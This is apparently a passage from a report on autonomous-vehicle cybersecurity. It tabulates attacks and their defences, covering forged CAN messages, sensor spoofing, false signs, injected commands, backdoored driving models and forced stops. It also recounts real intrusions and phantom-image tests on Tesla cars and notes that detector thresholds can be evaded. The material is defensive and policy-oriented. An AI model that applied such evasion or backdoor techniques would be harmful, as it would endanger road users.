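| Corrupted messages | Checksums, counters, timeouts | A forged message with a correct checksum | Declared: error checks are part of the CAN standard |
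| Forged messages | Authentication codes | A compromised unit that has the key | Tested: some Toyotas refuse openpilot's commands, other models obey them |
| Intruded processes | Isolation, signed software | False data in a permitted message | Law: prevent and detect unauthorised access. Tested: researchers broke into a Tesla's internal networks |
| Satellite spoofing | Outlier test, comparison with other sensors | A slow drift | Law: verify satellite messages. Declared: K2's robotaxis |
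| Sensor injection | Self-tests, sensor fusion | False signals that agree with each other | Law: assess interference with sensors |
| Printed patterns | Tracking, memory of signs, maps | A false sign in a plausible place | Tested: four cars resisted most attempts to hide signs, but two cars displayed false ones |
| Written commands | Separate trajectory check | A wrong manoeuvre that appears safe | Nothing public known |
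| Poisoned models | Software signatures | A backdoor planted before signing | Law: manage supplier risks. Nothing public known about checks for backdoors |
| Forced stops | Remote assistance, pulling over | Many cars that need help at once | Tested: traffic cones immobilised robotaxis in service |

The European assessment describes how researchers broke into a Tesla Model 3 in 2023. They entered through Bluetooth, moved from an entertainment app to the wireless chip and the operating system, and then got past the security gateway to the CAN buses. They needed a separate weakness to get past each of the car's several barriers. This is evidence that production cars have internal isolation and that it can fail.

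The sign tests recorded only what appeared on the display, but the NIS Cooperation Group also describes a 2020 experiment that affected a production car's driving. Researchers inserted a road sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for a split second, and a Tesla Model X on Autopilot suddenly stopped in the middle of the road. An image of a pedestrian projected onto the road also made Autopilot brake. In these tests, a false image passed every check between the camera and the brakes of a car on sale at the time, but Tesla has since changed its software substantially, so a current model may react differently.

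The law requires makers to deliver updates securely but leaves them to verify the content themselves, which weakens its protection against poisoned models. The European assessment concludes that existing measures do not adequately cover an update that the maker or a supplier has deliberately made malicious. The car would install such an update because its signature would be genuine.

Someone could also force a stop through the manufacturer's access to a vehicle. The assessment reports that in 2025 a European bus operator found an undisclosed function that would let the manufacturer stop the operator's buses remotely or disable them. There is no suggestion that the manufacturer used it, but anyone who gained control of the function could stop the buses without fooling a sensor.

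### The 2020 claim after six years

Cheng and colleagues' claim that run-time protection is generally lacking was already wrong about internal faults in production cars when they made it. Tesla had activated its duplicated computer in 2019, and production cars had long checked their messages for damage. Later evidence, particularly Waymo's account of its backup systems, makes the claim even harder to defend.

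It is also too broad when applied to attacks. Some cars authenticate their steering commands, and Tesla's computer rejects unsigned software. Regulation 155 took effect in 2021 and has since required carmakers in many countries to address intrusion and report on it.

The narrower claim, that few defences protect the whole driving stack, has much stronger support. Of the 53 papers that Shen and colleagues surveyed in 2022, 48 presented new attacks and only 8 presented effective new defences. Sghaier and colleagues still described security for software-based vehicles as "significantly underdeveloped" in 2025. Both surveys cover research, not products, so they can't show what companies have built privately. But no maker seems to have publicly demonstrated a system that recognises a false sensor reading as an attack and responds safely while driving. Guardauto would not have closed this gap because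 it does not cover physical attacks on sensors.

### Why makers publish so little

There is a reasonable security argument for secrecy. Tests of SAVIOR showed that an attacker who knows a detector's threshold can stay just below it. Regulation 155 allows makers to submit sensitive design information in confidence, and authorities share approval documents through a secure database, so regulators may know much more than the public.

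But a company could keep its thresholds secret and still publish which kinds of attack it tested, how often its cars responded safely and how many false alarms occurred. Message authentication similarly remains secure when everyone knows the formula, as long as the key stays secret. Currently, even a buyer who read the study of four production cars could not learn which one had missed the stop sign.

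Another common answer is that several layers of sensors provide protection. K2 gave this answer about satellite interference in Abu Dhabi. It is convincing for crude attacks on one sensor, but less so for a false sign that only the camera can read or an attack that misleads every sensor. Zhu and colleagues carried out the latter kind of attack on a test vehicle with two small objects. Companies could strengthen the argument by publishing tests in which one sensor gives a false reading and the system has to reject it based on the others.

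Makers can also point out that known attacks are rare. The European assessment found no recorded attack that directly targeted a vehicle's onboard AI, but it also warned that such an attack would be difficult to prove because the systems are complex.

Regulation 155's duty to preserve data could gradually improve this evidence, but makers send their annual reports to approval authorities, not to the public. An authority could publish the yearly number of suspected attacks on sensors without explaining how any car detected them.
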